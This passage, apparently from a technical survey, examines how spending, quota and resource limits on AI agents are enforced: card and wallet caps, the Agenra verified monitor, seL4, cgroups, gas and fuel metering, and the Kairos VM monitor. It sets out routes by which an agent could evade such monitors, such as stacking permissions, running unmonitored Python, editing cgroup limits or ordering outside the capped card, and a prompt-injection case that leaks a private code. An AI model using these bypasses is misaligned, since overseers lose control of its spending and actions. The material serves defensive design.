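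The agent cannot change the allowance without the wallet owner's authority. If it has that authority, it can create a second permission, and two permissions for $100 a day allow $200 a day. Coinbase includes an arbitrary number in each permission so that otherwise identical ones can coexist. The allowance limits what leaves the office's wallet, which may differ from what the agent spends. If the agent can draw $100 a day into a wallet of its own, it can save for three days and spend $300 at once.

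Of the three designs, this comes closest to a reference monitor for payments from a single wallet. Outsiders can read the contract's code and the total it stores. An outside review of the permission system, Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions ERC-6492 Audit*, found possible confusion about one withdrawal function and edge-case risks in handling malformed groups of permissions. The review is useful but falls well short of the exhaustive testing Anderson called for. The trusted computing base also includes the wallet, the currency's own contract and the blockchain.

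Coinbase explains that the contract that manages permissions becomes an owner of the wallet so that it can move money. A serious fault in that contract could therefore expose everything in the wallet, not just the day's $100. The wallet's other owners can also spend without using the permission, so complete mediation depends on keeping their keys away from the agent. The office can limit both risks by keeping only a few days' money in the wallet.

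### When the final charge differs

Card payments can break the admission rule, because a seller can sometimes collect more than the issuer approved and reserved. In Stripe's example, a seller receives authorization for $75 and then collects $92. If an agent with a $100 daily limit had already spent $25 that day, it would have been exactly at its limit when the payment was approved and $17 over it when the seller collected. Stripe warns that later tips and fees can push spending over a limit.

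The issuer does not check the limit again at capture. According to Stripe, captures for approved authorizations always succeed, even if the company has since deactivated the card. Capture normally happens within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. If a seller waits too long, Stripe makes the held money available again, but the seller may still collect it. As with the timeout refunds in the previous section, the agent can then spend the same money twice.

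In a forced capture, a seller takes payment without an authorization, or even after the issuer has declined one. A small prepaid balance does not prevent this. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* explains that forced captures can take a card's balance below zero. In developer notes for another card program, sampoder says that the program cannot block them. Some forced captures are legitimate, such as the charge for a meal bought on an aircraft whose card terminal has no internet connection.

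Subscriptions create a longer gap. An agent may start a free trial with a $0 card check, which Stripe approves by default if it passes basic security checks. A month later, the service requests $60. That request counts against the limit on the day it arrives, and the issuer can decline it, but the office may still owe the money. Charges may continue even after the card expires, because Stripe permits recurring authorizations on expired cards, so the office has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them.

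A stricter cap would count the whole commitment at the start, so a year's subscription at $60 a month would use $720 of the cap. The card issuer cannot apply this rule on its own. The payment request includes the amount due now but not the terms the agent accepted, so the check has to happen where the agent places the order.

Refunds cause the opposite error. If Monday's $60 cartridge is returned and the refund arrives on Thursday, an enforcer that subtracts the refund from Thursday's total would let the agent buy $160 of goods that day. A daily cap on purchases should leave refunds out.

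The wallet avoids most of these problems because it sends a fixed amount, and the seller cannot take more without another payment. However, the office cannot dispute that payment through a card network. AP2 works with several kinds of payment and has the same gaps as whichever one the agent uses. Its signed mandates would help the office prove that it agreed to pay $75, not $92. With a Stripe card, the office has 110 days after the transaction clears to submit a dispute. Winning the dispute would return the $17, but only after the limit had failed.

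Setting the card limit below the cap leaves room for ordinary tips and fees. The $92 charge was about 23% above the authorized amount, so an office that expects increases of up to 25% could set its card limit to $80 and normally stay within $100. Forced captures could still exceed the cap whatever the margin, because they do not depend on the approved amount.

### Orders that never reach the limit

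Even a perfect limit on one card or wallet covers only payments made with it. An agent with an email account could order $5,000 of paper from a supplier that invoices at the end of the month. It could also use a card saved in the office's account with an online shop, or accept a contract with a cancellation fee. The issuer of the limited card sees none of this when the agent places the order, but the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) may still have to pay.

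The usual reply is that the principal can issue only one instrument, such as a single virtual card, and give the agent no other way to pay. This is good advice, and it can make the limit cover every payment, but it requires a good deal more than issuing one card:

- The agent must have no access to saved cards, shop accounts with credit, or browsers where an employee is logged in to a bank.
- It must not be able to create cards, cardholders or wallet permissions, or obtain them from another agent.
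- Sellers must take full payment when the agent orders, with no later fees or renewals.
- The principal must make sure that the agent cannot accept other obligations on its behalf, for example by telling suppliers to reject any unpaid order from the agent.

An office can meet these requirements for an agent whose only purchasing tool accepts a product number from an approved list and pays a fixed price immediately. They are much harder to meet for an agent that can browse the web and send email, because it can find sellers the office has never heard of and agree to their terms. Giving that agent a single card can limit what the office pays by card, but the office could still owe far more under the terms the agent agreed to.

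## A quota monitor with a machine-checked core

An office that relies on Stripe's spending limits has to trust software it cannot examine. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a monitor for agents' tool calls whose core comes with computer-checked proofs. They wrote the core in Lean, a language that lets programmers state theorems about a program and use a small checker to confirm every step of the proofs. Of the enforcers covered so far, Agenra is the most serious attempt to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be verifiable.

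Agenra limits how often an agent does something, not how much it spends. Each permission covers an action, such as sending a message to a certain address, and has a quota, the number of times the agent may use it. Shivakumar and colleagues call such permissions consumable because each use leaves fewer. A quota can still limit spending if the permission also caps each payment, since three payments of at most $60 each cannot total more than $180. But Agenra counts every payment as one use, whatever its size, so it does not keep a running total in dollars.

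### Sending one report to Alice

In the paper's main example, an agent has to select the publishable fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her those fields at most once. A tool called Sanitize selects the fields, and a directory supplies the address. The user and the application's developer each provide a list of permissions, and each list allows one send. The call to send the report goes through five steps.

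1. The agent proposes the call. It refers to the text and the address by handles, which are labels for stored results, so it cannot name one text and send another.
2. Python code translates the handles and passes the request to the Lean program, which runs as a separate process and keeps the record of past use.
3. The Lean program retrieves the stored values. It checks that the text is public and came from Sanitize, that the address is the one the directory gave, and that both lists have a send left.
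4. If every check passes, the Lean program deducts one send from each list. Otherwise it deducts nothing and refuses the call.
5. Python runs the mail tool and reports the outcome to the Lean program, which records it before the agent receives a handle for the result.

The Lean program counts each send against the quota before the mail tool runs and never reverses the count. A send still counts if the mail server returns an error, because the message may have gone out anyway. This is simpler than the protocol by Zhu and Wang, which keeps an uncertain payment charged until evidence arrives. Agenra guarantees at most one attempt, but it doesn't guarantee delivery. A brief network fault can therefore use up the only send, and Alice then never gets the report.

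These checks add little delay. In tests with three to five calls per task, the median task took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds. That is up to twice as long as with a version written entirely in Python, but far less than a single model call usually takes.

### What Lean has checked

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permission's counter ever exceeds its quota. Lean has checked central parts of the argument, including how the program chooses which permission to charge and that it charges before a tool runs. Many of these proofs are about the functions the monitor runs, rather than a separate model that the code might not match. Agenra's users still have to trust Lean's compiler, just as users of Khan's Rust library have to trust its compiler. For the operating-system kernel seL4, researchers have extended a proof to the compiled program, but this took far more effort.

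The guarantee depends on four further assumptions:

- The monitor handles one call at a time. A lock enforces this and rules out the race between simultaneous calls, but the agent cannot run tools in parallel.
- Each tool does only what its declaration states. If a mail tool silently retries after a timeout, it may send two messages for one charge. In one of the paper's tests, a tool performed more deletions than its declaration listed, and the monitor let the undeclared deletion through.
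- The Python code is correct. It translates the permissions into Lean's format, converts handles, and must run exactly the call that the Lean program approved.
- Nobody can modify the monitor or the path from an approved call to the tool. If a framework logs a refusal as an error and then runs the tool anyway, the proof is worth nothing.

The last assumption is hard to meet when an agent can run its own code. Agenra's Python layer recognizes genuine handles by their identity as objects in the program's memory, which, according to the paper, "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". As with a framework's counter, an agent that can only propose calls cannot bypass this check, but model-written Python in the same process could call the mail function without the Lean program recording it.

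So the proofs make the counting trustworthy, but protection from tampering still depends on ordinary Python and on how the developer sets up the system. A developer could strengthen that protection by keeping the Python layer and the mail password in a process that the agent's code cannot reach, much as He and Yu keep cloud credentials with their broker.

### How a wider permission can block an allowed task

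Agenra's other contribution concerns changes to permissions. When each permission has its own quota, making a permission more generous can cause the monitor to refuse actions it previously allowed. People who run agents revise quotas and permissions often, and they may assume that a more generous permission can only allow more.

Suppose an agent has a list of two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once. For each deletion, the monitor goes down the list and counts the deletion against the first permission that covers the file and has uses left. The developer then widens the first permission to cover "A or B".

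| Deletions the agent tries | Original list | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | A allowed, B refused |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A again | One allowed, one refused | Both allowed |

When the agent deletes A under the new list, the monitor counts the deletion against the widened permission, because that permission comes first and now covers A. The agent then cannot delete B, because the other permission covers only A, so a legitimate sequence that used to work fails. The widening also lets the agent delete A twice, once under each permission, which the developer never meant to allow.

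Ordinary testing could easily miss both problems, because each single deletion still works, and so does deleting B and then A.

A cleverer monitor could charge the narrower permission for A and save the wider one for B, although the agent could still delete A twice. But no monitor can always choose correctly without knowing which calls will follow. Suppose one permission covers A or B, the other covers A or C, and each allows one use. If the agent starts with A, the monitor has to charge one of them. Charging "A or B" blocks a later B, and charging "A or C" blocks a later C. Shivakumar and colleagues have checked this result in Lean and credit it to Barth and Mitchell, who proved it for digital media licences in 2006.

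The difficulty disappears if every action counts toward one total. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) describe contracts for agents that test websites for weaknesses in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. A contract lists the permitted targets and actions and sets one budget for each resource, such as 10,000 web requests. They prove that any run that satisfies a stricter contract also satisfies a looser one, provided that both measure resource use in the same way. Raising a budget or permitting another action therefore never blocks a run that the old contract allowed. A developer who needs only a cap on total resource use should prefer a single total to overlapping quotas.

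### Fifty-one changes and a second send

Where separate quotas are necessary, Agenra can check a change before anyone installs it. It checks whether every sequence of calls, of any length, allowed under the old list of permissions is still allowed under the new one. Some changes pass because of their form, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same action.

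For other changes, the Python code proposes a table that pairs states of the old counters with states of the new ones. The Lean program then checks that every call allowed from an old state is also allowed from the new state paired with it, and that the two resulting states are also paired in the table. If this holds from the starting pair onwards, the new list allows every sequence of calls that the old list allowed. If the Python code proposes a wrong table, Lean rejects it.

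Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 of the changes kept all the allowed sequences and 30 lost at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. It certified 16 by their form and five with a table.

This is a good result, but the authors wrote the 51 changes themselves, so it doesn't show how often the check would succeed on real maintenance. They also tested one change from a real project, Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps. Dyad had raised its agent's free allowance from five messages to ten, and Agenra certified the increase. Agenra's model doesn't fully match Dyad, which gives back the quota when a message fails and renews it after a while. The model does neither.

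The check ensures that a change does not break existing work, but not that the change is safe. In the report task, raising the quota for directory lookups from one to two lets the agent confirm Alice's address before sending. Agenra certifies this change, which is harmless. It also certifies raising the send quota from one to two, because the agent can still do everything it could before. But the agent can then send the report twice, which the task forbids.

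Agenra has a separate search for such problems, which explores possible runs up to a chosen length. With a quota of one send, it examined about 12.3 million points in the tree of runs of up to eight events in about two and a half minutes and found no violation. With a quota of two, it found the second send. The search grows too quickly for long tasks, since a limit of six events instead of eight required only 66,575 points and less than a second. Somebody also has to define what counts as a violation, so the search can find a second send only if that definition rules out two sends.

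In both versions of the task, the monitor works correctly. It counts every send against the quota before it goes out and stops at the limit. With the higher quota, the limit is wrong, and no proof about the monitor can show that. The same would happen if a developer typed $1,000 instead of $100, or confused the units as in Khan's example.

The paper's own policy for the report task had such a gap. The original version required the text to be public but did not require it to come from Sanitize, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. When calls recorded during trials with language models were replayed, the original policy admitted five that a simple hand-written check refused. The revised policy adds the missing rule, which refuses all five and still allows every legitimate order of steps. The hand-written check had no proofs, but it did better than the verified monitor on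 those five calls because its author had included the right requirement.

### When the wrong call uses up the budget

Even a well-chosen quota does not determine which calls will use it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows this with proofs in Isabelle, a proof checker similar in purpose to Lean. The study examines 25 small example agents, each following a plan fixed before it reads anything from outsiders. Planted text may still lead the language model to make a call outside the plan.

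One of the examples, Budget Race, has a budget of one outgoing message. The plan is to read an email and, if it asks for a meeting, reply with the user's calendar. Planted text leads the model to first make an unplanned call that sends out a private code. That call uses up the budget, so the monitor refuses the planned reply. Dongol proves that the agent sends at most one message, as the budget requires. The private code still leaks and the reply is never sent, because a budget limits how many calls the agent makes but not which ones.

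A companion example, Budget First, reverses the order. The plan uses up the budget by sending the calendar before the agent reads the email. Dongol proves that the monitor then refuses every later attempt to send, whatever the planted text asks for. He advises using up budgets before untrusted content arrives, which is sound but often impractical, since an agent usually has to read a request before it can answer.

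Approving the exact call is more widely useful. If the user approves a specific reply, the monitor allows only that reply, so a message with different content cannot take its place. In Dongol's model, every approved reply eventually goes out, as long as the language model eventually stops following planted instructions. An observer who can time the messages may still learn a little about the user's data. Agenra offers a similar approval, valid for one call with exact contents.

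Agenra's report task has its own small budget race. The agent may use Sanitize only once. If it uses Sanitize on an unrelated document, it can no longer prepare the real report or finish the task, even though the monitor has enforced the quota correctly. Shivakumar and colleagues fix this by adding a rule that allows only the private report as input to Sanitize.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose an agent has $100 and must pay a $60 invoice after doing some research. If a misleading web page leads it to spend $50 on pointless searches, the cap still holds but the invoice goes unpaid. The developer can prevent this by reserving $60 for the invoice and leaving $40 for everything else, though the agent can still waste the $40.

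Dongol's proofs cover only agents with a fixed plan, because they compare each agent with a version of itself that ignores planted text. Many agents instead choose each call as they go. The point about budgets applies to them too, since a counter includes every call, whether or not it is useful.

### Complete mediation as an assumption

All these proofs concern calls that reach the monitor. None of them establishes that every call does.

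David and colleagues' main theorem is that, whatever sequence of actions an agent proposes, the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract, including its budgets. The proof works like the argument for the admission rule. An empty record satisfies any contract, and the monitor adds an action only if the record will still satisfy the contract. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about the language model.

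The theorem depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every action with an outside effect must reach the monitor before it happens, correctly described, and must not happen if the monitor refuses it. Suppose an agent uses its full budget of 10,000 web requests, then makes 500 more through a program that bypasses the monitor. The recorded requests satisfy the contract, and the theorem remains true, but the website has received 10,500 requests. David and colleagues exclude such bypasses from the guarantee. They use Lean to check the mathematics and state that it does not validate claims about a deployment.

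The description also has to state correctly how much of the budget the action will use. In David and colleagues' model, other software supplies this amount before the monitor decides. That is simple when every request counts as one, but when the budget is in bytes, the size of a website's response is unknown in advance. They leave this case to a reservation scheme or a later deduction, and develop neither.

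Dongol lists complete mediation among seven conditions that a real system must meet for his theorems to apply. He also assumes that the monitor decides one request at a time, so software that issues calls in parallel must order them. Shivakumar and colleagues make the same two assumptions and note that the proofs for FORGE, another system that enforces rules on agents' calls, also rely on complete mediation. Zhu and Wang's proofs about delegated budgets rely on it too.

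*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, about 910 lines of Python that check an agent's tool calls, and claims that it has all three of Anderson's properties. The claim of complete mediation depends on the operator installing the monitor as the only link between the agent and its tools, so that "there is no alternative path". This is reasonable for an agent that can only call those tools, but an agent with a shell may be able to contact a service directly unless the operator has blocked the connection. Developers can also build the monitor into an agent's program, but then, like a framework's counter, it covers only the calls they route through it.

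Chinaei's case for verifiability is also weaker than Agenra's. The same input always leads to the same decision, and developers can test each layer of checks separately, but the paper does not prove that the Python code implements the rules correctly.

Researchers assume complete mediation because proving that no other route exists would require an accurate description of the rest of the machine, including its other programs, network connections and stored passwords. The proof would stop applying whenever somebody installed a new program or saved another password. Exclusive credentials and a firewall make the assumption much more plausible, and operators can test both, but the tests will not provide the certainty of a Lean proof.

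Moving the check closer to the hardware helps cover more routes, but it can hide what the agent is doing. David and colleagues point out that a check in the operating system can identify which server a program contacts, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't identify what kind of web request the program makes. It could block every connection to a paid service, but it couldn't distinguish a free request from one that costs $5.

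## Limits on processor time and memory enforced below the agent

The operating system can measure processor time and memory directly, unlike the cost of a web request. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and allocates both. Every program needs them, so a cap in the kernel covers the scripts an agent writes as well as the tools it declares.

How well such a cap meets Anderson's conditions depends mostly on the kernel. Linux, which runs most servers, is far too large for anyone to verify, while seL4 is small enough that researchers have proved its code correct. Developers can also run an agent's code in an interpreter that counts every instruction against the cap.

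### Control groups in Linux

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the official documentation, describes a control group as a way to organize processes (running programs) in a hierarchy and distribute resources among them. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a four-processor machine, creates a control group for it and sets two limits.

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | 50000 100000 | At most 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds |
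| memory.max | 2G | At most 2 gigabytes of memory at any moment |

If the agent runs its tests on all four processors at once, the group uses up its 50 milliseconds of processor time in 12.5 milliseconds, and everything in it waits for the remaining 87.5 milliseconds of the period. The tests still finish, but more slowly.

The memory limit is harsher. When the group reaches 2 gigabytes, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by discarding copies of files that it can read from disk again. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group. That process could be the agent's framework, so it makes sense to run the framework and the code the agent writes in separate groups.

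The processor setting limits the rate of use, not the total. At half a processor, an agent can use 12 processor-hours every day it runs. A deadline caps the total, since an agent stopped after two hours can use at most about one processor-hour. A supervising program can also read the group's total from the kernel and stop the group when the total reaches the cap. The group can exceed the cap between checks, but the rate limit keeps the excess small. With a check every ten seconds, the excess is at most about five processor-seconds.

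Enforcing a memory limit does not require a running total of past use, because freed memory becomes available again. It also does not require an estimate, because the kernel allocates memory in blocks of known size and can compare the exact amount with the limit beforehand.

### Child processes and nested groups

A new process starts in its parent's control group and shares the group's limits. The kernel adds up the use of all processes in the group, so a program can't exceed the limits by starting children. Linux also has an older limit on processor time that applies to each process separately, so a program with a limit of 60 seconds could start 100 children and use 6,000 seconds more.

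Groups can contain other groups, and the kernel counts each use against the process's own group and every group above it. A developer could therefore give two workers 40 milliseconds each inside a group limited to 50. Ye and Tan's conservation law would reject this split because the shares add up to 80, but it is safe because the outer group still limits the workers to a combined 50. It also wastes less than a strict split, since one worker can use 40 while the other is idle. The kernel can enforce the combined limit because it measures every use on the machine as it happens, which a coordinator with workers on several machines cannot do.

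### Why the whole Linux kernel needs trust

For ordinary programs on one machine, control groups come close to complete mediation, with some exceptions. Unless an option is on, the memory limit does not count huge pages, which are large blocks of memory that administrators set aside for programs such as databases. Heo points to a separate control for these pages. Researchers have also found cases in which Linux charged work to the wrong group.

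The agent's permissions determine whether the limits are tamperproof. The limits are stored in files, and an agent with administrator rights could edit those files to raise them or move itself to another group. The agent should therefore run under an ordinary account, with no access to any service that creates groups or starts programs outside the agent's group.

Even then, the limits hold only if the rest of the kernel works. All of Linux's kernel code runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can change anything in memory, including the counters and the limits. A bug in a network driver can therefore defeat a cap even if the code that enforces it is flawless.

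Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. He argues that such systems have thousands of faults even if code has improved since that rule appeared. He also cites a vulnerability list that shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. Anderson's panel had already rejected a far smaller operating system as too large to verify.

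An agent merely stuck in a loop is very unlikely to trigger a kernel exploit by chance, so a control group is a good defence against accidents. It is weaker against an agent that looks for such flaws, or one directed by an attacker who already has an exploit.

### Processor time as a right in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only the code that has to run in privileged mode does so. Device drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs, so the kernel can prevent a faulty driver from altering its records. Heiser gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

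Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they use. *FlaRe*, a paper on scheduling processor time, describes capabilities as "unforgeable tokens" that programs can pass on to grant access to a resource and later revoke it. The kernel stores the tokens, and a program can only refer to the ones it holds, so copying another program's reference to a capability gives it no access. This makes capabilities much safer than the access keys that agents use for paid services, which are pieces of text that work for anyone who copies them.

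*Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to processor time. It introduced scheduling contexts, objects that represent a right to run. Each has a budget and a period, and the kernel lets its holder run for no more than the budget in any period. In Heiser's example, a network driver gets 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of a processor.

The seL4 Foundation's tutorial *MCS Extensions* explains how the seL4 kernel allocates processor time. The kernel runs a thread, a sequence of instructions within a program, only if the thread has a scheduling context with time in it. Each context serves one thread at a time. Setting a context's budget requires a further capability, one for each processor. An agent without this capability can start more threads, but it cannot give them any time beyond what it already has.

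### A limit with no reset to exploit

Linux refills a program's processor quota at the start of each period, so the program can use one full quota just before the refill and another just after it. seL4 prevents this by returning each piece of used time one full period after the program began using it. The table shows an example with a budget of 20 milliseconds and a period of 100 milliseconds.

| Time | What happens | Budget left | When the used time returns |
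|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The program runs for 5 ms and pauses | 15 ms | 5 ms at 100 ms |
| 60 ms | It runs for 15 ms | 0 ms | 15 ms at 160 ms |
| 75 ms | It wants to continue but has to wait | 0 ms | |
| 100 ms | It gets 5 ms back and uses them | 0 ms | 5 ms at 200 ms |
| 160 ms | It gets 15 ms back | 15 ms | |

The program runs for at most 20 milliseconds in any 100-millisecond period. If the limit instead reset at the fixed 100-millisecond mark, the program could run without a break from 80 to 120 milliseconds.

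Tracking the pieces takes memory, and by default a context has room for only two. A program that stops and starts more often loses the rest of its budget until the next period. Developers can make room for more pieces, but this adds scheduling work. Like Zhang's rule for ambiguous outcomes, the default may give the agent less than its allowance but never more.

A scheduling context also limits only the rate of processor use, so capping the total again requires a supervisor. The kernel can notify the supervisor whenever a thread's budget runs out and report how much time the thread has used. The supervisor can add up these reports and take away the thread's scheduling context when the total reaches the cap. The thread then stops but, unlike a killed thread, can continue later if it is granted more time. However, the supervisor becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the kernel's proofs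 do not cover the supervisor's arithmetic.

Programs often call other programs, known as servers, to do work such as reading a file. On seL4, a server can run on its caller's processor-time budget, so the time it uses counts against the caller.

At startup, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all free memory, and that program divides them among the others. A program that needs something from the kernel, such as a new thread, must supply the memory for it. An agent's memory cap is therefore the memory it holds capabilities for, and the kernel enforces it without a counter. Khan's move-only budgets follow a similar principle, but the kernel enforces this cap on running code in any language.

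### What the seL4 proofs cover

The first correctness proof for seL4 took 11 person-years. Heiser reports that it used 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code, and that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, which describes precisely what the kernel should do. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, verifying it would take about a million times the effort.

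The central proof is of functional correctness. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that this means the C code does exactly what the specification describes. Some versions have further proofs. One shows that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Others show that the kernel stops programs from changing each other's data, or interfering with each other's access to resources, without authorization.

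The version with time budgets, called MCS, is newer, and its proofs are less complete. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that MCS was still unverified and that he expected the work to finish in 2027. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a proof for MCS, but only of functional correctness and only on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still in progress.

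That proof shows that the code handles budgets as the specification describes, but not that the specification always keeps a program within its budget. Functional correctness also does not remove the need to trust the compiler. Release 16.0.0 also fixed a case on RISC-V in which a widely used compiler mistranslated the call a program makes to give up the processor.

The exact timing also depends on how long the kernel's own operations take. Sillitoe (2026) says the kernel has changed so much that the original analysis of those times is now meaningless. Heiser reports a new analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

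All of these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, they also assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm, and about 1,200 lines of startup code work correctly. They further assume that devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

Such assumptions can fail. Release 16.0.0 of seL4 fixed a critical fault that let some programs crash the kernel on certain 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones. The fault was in the kernel's handling of the processor's cache, and the proofs assume that this handling is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes a later release that followed an audit of code outside the proofs, in which Anthropic reported several of the problems. The foundation knows of no functional correctness defect in the verified code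 since the first proof in 2009. This record is good evidence that verification works, and that anyone who relies on seL4 should check the parts without proofs most carefully.

For processor time and memory on one core, seL4 comes closer to meeting all three conditions than any other enforcer considered here. The kernel alone decides which thread runs, so complete mediation is part of the design that the proof covers, whereas in Agenra it was only an assumption.

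Using seL4 for an agent is much harder because seL4 has no file system or network software, and most coding agents rely on Linux tools. The usual solution is to run Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 can limit like any other program, so faults in that copy of Linux matter much less for the cap. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that the RISC-V version with time budgets doesn't support virtual machines, so nobody can yet run an ordinary Linux agent under a version of seL4 with verified time budgets.

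### Charging for every instruction

Both kernels measure time with a clock. Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs, counts instructions instead. Many computers have to run each program and agree on the result. If each used its own clock to decide when to stop the program, a fast machine would get further than a slow one.

The network charges for every instruction in a unit called gas. Users set a gas limit for each transaction and offer a price per unit. Before the program starts, the network reserves the most the gas could cost, and afterward it refunds the cost of any unused gas. A spending cap needs the same sequence of reservation and settlement.

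Suppose a program loads the number 0 and then adds 1 to it forever. Each round of its loop has five instructions. In Ethereum's original price list, marking the start of the loop costs 1 gas, loading the number 1 costs 3, adding costs 3, loading the address of the loop's start costs 3 and jumping there costs 8, for a total of 18. The next table shows what happens if the program has 100 gas, not counting the flat charge for the transaction.

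| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Load the number 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Complete five rounds | 90 | 7 |
| Mark the start of the loop | 1 | 6 |
| Load the number 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Add | 3 | 0 |
| Load the address of the loop's start | Needs 3 | Program stops |

The network checks the remaining gas before each instruction, so the program never uses more than 100 gas. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee, because its computers have already done the work.

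WebAssembly is a compact program format for web browsers and servers, and compilers can translate many programming languages into it. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, can limit how much a program executes with a counter called fuel. By default, most instructions use one unit, and Wasmtime stops the program with an error when the fuel runs out. For speed, Wasmtime checks the counter when a function starts and at each round of a loop, so a program can run past zero by at most the short stretch of code between two checks.

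Counting instructions makes a limit repeatable. A program with the same input and the same fuel stops at the same place on a laptop and on a server, while a time limit might let it finish on only one of them. This helps developers test how an agent behaves at its cap.

### The underpriced instruction

An enforcer can count every instruction correctly and still fail to limit the resource that matters. In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly requested the size of other programs' code. Each request was charged only 20 gas, Ethereum's unit for metering computation, but it could force a computer to read from its disk, which takes far longer than an addition. Ethereum's developers estimated that the attacker's transactions made about 50,000 of these requests per block, the batch in which the network processes transactions. The network slowed down badly,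 even though the meter counted every operation and every transaction stayed within its gas limit.

An upgrade in October raised the gas charged for the instruction from 20 to 700, so a million gas could cover only 1,428 size requests, down from 50,000. The upgrade also raised the charges for several other operations. Reading a stored value, for example, went from 50 gas to 200.

Suppose an instruction of type i takes time tᵢ and costs pᵢ gas. A program with G gas can run for at most

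G × the largest value of tᵢ / pᵢ.

If one instruction uses too little gas for the time it takes, it determines how long a program can run under a gas limit, because an attacker can write a program that does almost nothing else. For example, if an addition takes 10 nanoseconds and uses 3 gas, and a disk read takes 100 microseconds and uses 20, a million gas allows about 3 milliseconds of additions or 5 seconds of disk reads. Raising the charge for a read to 700 gas cuts the 5 seconds to about 0.14. Limits on the number of steps an agent can take have the same weakness.

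The right charge for an operation can change as hardware and data change. Ethereum raised its charge for reading a stored value to 800 gas in 2019 and to as much as 2,100 in 2021.

The cap on the attacker's own spending worked throughout, since no transaction cost more than its sender had agreed to pay. But gas failed to limit the network's time. An operator who wants to limit time should therefore also measure it directly, for example by running the interpreter inside a control group. Fuel then stops ordinary loops at a predictable point, and the kernel limits operations that take more time than their fuel values reflect.

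### Running an agent's scripts on fuel

Metered execution suits code that an agent writes for itself. A framework can give each script a supply of fuel and a maximum amount of memory. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files, the network or the framework's memory, and it can call only the outside functions that the developer supplies. This isolation keeps a script from resetting the spending counter, which ordinary Python code can do when an agent runs it inside the framework's process.

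WebAssembly is less convenient for running Python, which agents often write. The developer has to run a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, and the interpreter's instructions consume fuel as well as the script's. Some popular Python packages also include machine code that won't run in WebAssembly without conversion.

Calls to outside functions need to be metered separately, because fuel covers only what happens inside the interpreter. Suppose the developer supplies a search function that costs half a cent per call, and the agent writes a loop that calls it 1,000 times. If each iteration uses ten instructions, the script needs only about 10,000 units of fuel, which a computer uses in well under a second, but the searches cost $5. The search function should therefore reserve half a cent from a separate budget before each search. If it also does heavy work on the local machine, such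 as sorting the results, it should deduct fuel for that work, which Wasmtime allows.

Fuel meets the first two conditions for instructions inside the interpreter, as long as the runtime has no serious faults. Every instruction goes through the counting code, and the script cannot address the counter. Verification is harder because Wasmtime gets its speed from a complex compiler, and a fault there could let a script read or change memory outside its own area. A plain interpreter would be easier to examine but slower. Ethereum has a partial substitute for verification, because independent teams write separate versions of its software. If one version charges the wrong amount for gas, its results will differ from the others', which exposes the fault.

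### Kairos and the edge of a virtual machine

*Kairos* describes a monitor for an unmodified agent that may run any code. The agent works in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Changes to the user's working directory pass through a program on the host computer, and all network traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts it. A tool call and a script that have the same effect therefore look the same to the monitor. The monitoring adds only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

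The monitor can allow an action, refuse it or hold it until more evidence is available. For instance, if the agent creates a suspicious file, the monitor keeps the file in a temporary copy of the directory while the agent continues working. A second language model later decides whether to make the change permanent.

There is a strong case that the design achieves complete mediation, provided that the virtual machine has no other connection to the outside. The researchers assume the other two conditions: they take the host and the monitor to be correct and out of the attacker's reach, and they exclude escapes from the virtual machine. The trusted computing base includes the host's operating system, the software that runs the virtual machine and a general-purpose proxy, so it is far too large to test exhaustively.

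The *Kairos* benchmarks do not test the boundary either. They simulate tools inside one program, with no virtual machine, so *Kairos* replaces the boundary with an adapter that reports each simulated call to the monitor. In the main benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with *Kairos*. These results are good evidence about the monitor's decisions, but they do not show whether an agent could get around the monitor.

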